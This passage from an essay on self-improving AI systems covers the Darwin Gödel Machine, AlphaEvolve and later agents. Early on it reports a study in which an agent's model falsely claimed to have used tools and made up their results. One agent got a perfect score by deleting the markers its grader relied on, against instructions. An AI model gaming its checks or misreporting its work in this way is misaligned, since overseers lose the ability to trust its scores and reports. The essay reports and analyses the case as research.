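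### Better scores without better agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the assumption that an agent with a higher programming score is also better at improving agents. This is reasonable because editing an agent's code is a programming task. But the tests measure only part of what people want from an agent, and the self-improvement loop can build on flaws the tests miss.

Zhang and colleagues found an example when they used the system to address a different problem. The agents' language model sometimes wrote that it had used a tool, and even made up the result, without using the tool. The researchers inserted markers whenever an agent really used a tool, and the scoring program counted a false claim if those markers appeared in the model's own text.

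One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real progress on the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes in its line of descent, but it did so by removing the markers that the scoring program needed to detect false claims. It had been instructed to leave them alone. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the code.

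A Gödel machine could make a similar mistake if its utility function rewarded the wrong thing, because it proves only that a change will raise its score under that function.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, restricted their network access, and recorded every change. They report no sign of harmful behaviour in the main experiments. The agents couldn't edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. A coding agent could in principle rewrite those rules, but the researchers left this for later work because it might require far more computing.

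### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs of almost any kind, as long as a computer can score them. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function. Gemini language models read some earlier programs and their scores, then propose edits. The system runs and scores each edited program, and stores promising ones for use in later proposals. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection.

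Someone using AlphaEvolve to improve a chess engine's evaluation function might have each version play 1,000 games and use the results as its score. To save time, AlphaEvolve can run a few easy tests on new programs first and run the slower tests only on those that pass.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, the first improvement on a 1969 method for this case. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. They chose problems that a computer could score, and AlphaEvolve can't work on questions that need manual experiments.

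AlphaEvolve also improved some of the technology behind its own language models. Novikov, quoted in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, says that it improved the running time of an important piece of code by 23%, which saved 1% of the cost of training Gemini. That code therefore probably accounted for only about a twentieth of the training cost. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system to help design its next generation of AI chips.

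This creates a loop, because AlphaEvolve works better with better language models and can speed up their training. But people complete the loop by deciding which code AlphaEvolve should work on, writing the evaluation function, adopting the result, and training the next model. The evaluation function for training code measures how fast the code runs, and the score would be the same if the code were going to train a weather model.

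### Later systems

Some later systems change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine left fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), both Hyperagents, a 2026 system, and the earlier Gödel Agent can edit the procedures that modify them. Such a system could, for example, fix its own weaknesses and also change how it looks for them.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other approaches. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a software problem, rather than in a separate round of improvement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's "clade" is, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. This comes closer to Schmidhuber's idea, because the value of a rewrite depends partly on the later rewrites it makes possible. An agent with a mediocre score may be worth keeping if its descendants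 do well. But such a measure can guide the search without any agent planning what its descendants will do.

### Editing one's own code without aiming to improve

"Self-improving" can mean that a system changes its own code and gets better, or that it changes its code because it aims to get better. Only the second requires a goal of self-improvement, and that goal may be a means to something else.

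| System | What proposes changes? | What evaluates them? | Does any part represent the future system as itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Small programs run by the proof searcher | A proof about expected utility | Yes, the axioms describe its code and the proof compares its own futures |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | o1 suggests a change and the parent writes it | Programming tests and a fixed outer program | The design doesn't require it |
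| AlphaEvolve | Gemini models | An evaluation function that a person supplies | No, even when the result helps to train its models |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's parent agents edit copies of their own code, but they could do the same job on another agent's code. In one comparison, the starting agent made every edit, so after the first generation it was usually working on a different agent, with the same kind of task. The instructions to o1, which are to plan how to improve the agent's coding ability, also refer to it simply as "the coding agent."

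The language model might recognise the code as its own, and might even prefer one future version to another. Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't test either possibility. The agents can improve without such a preference, because the outer program chooses the parents and runs the tests regardless of how the agents represent themselves.

Yudkowsky would count a Go program that rewrote its own code and tested the results as more consequentialist than AlphaGo. That is fair if the program chooses to rewrite itself because it predicts that doing so will win more games. But the same improvement could occur without that choice if an outer program triggers a rewrite every hour and keeps the versions that win. The same outer program would improve a spreadsheet if a person applied it to one.

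We could tell the two cases apart by making self-improvement useless. Suppose an agent already had the best possible code for its tasks, but scored below 100% because some tasks were impossible. The Darwin Gödel Machine would still keep making new versions until its 80 rounds were over. A Gödel machine can reconsider whether to keep searching for improvements. Schmidhuber describes one that might spend 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware, if it could prove that this would increase its total reward. It might instead delete its own proof searcher in an environment where the best policy is to repeat one simple action for ever.
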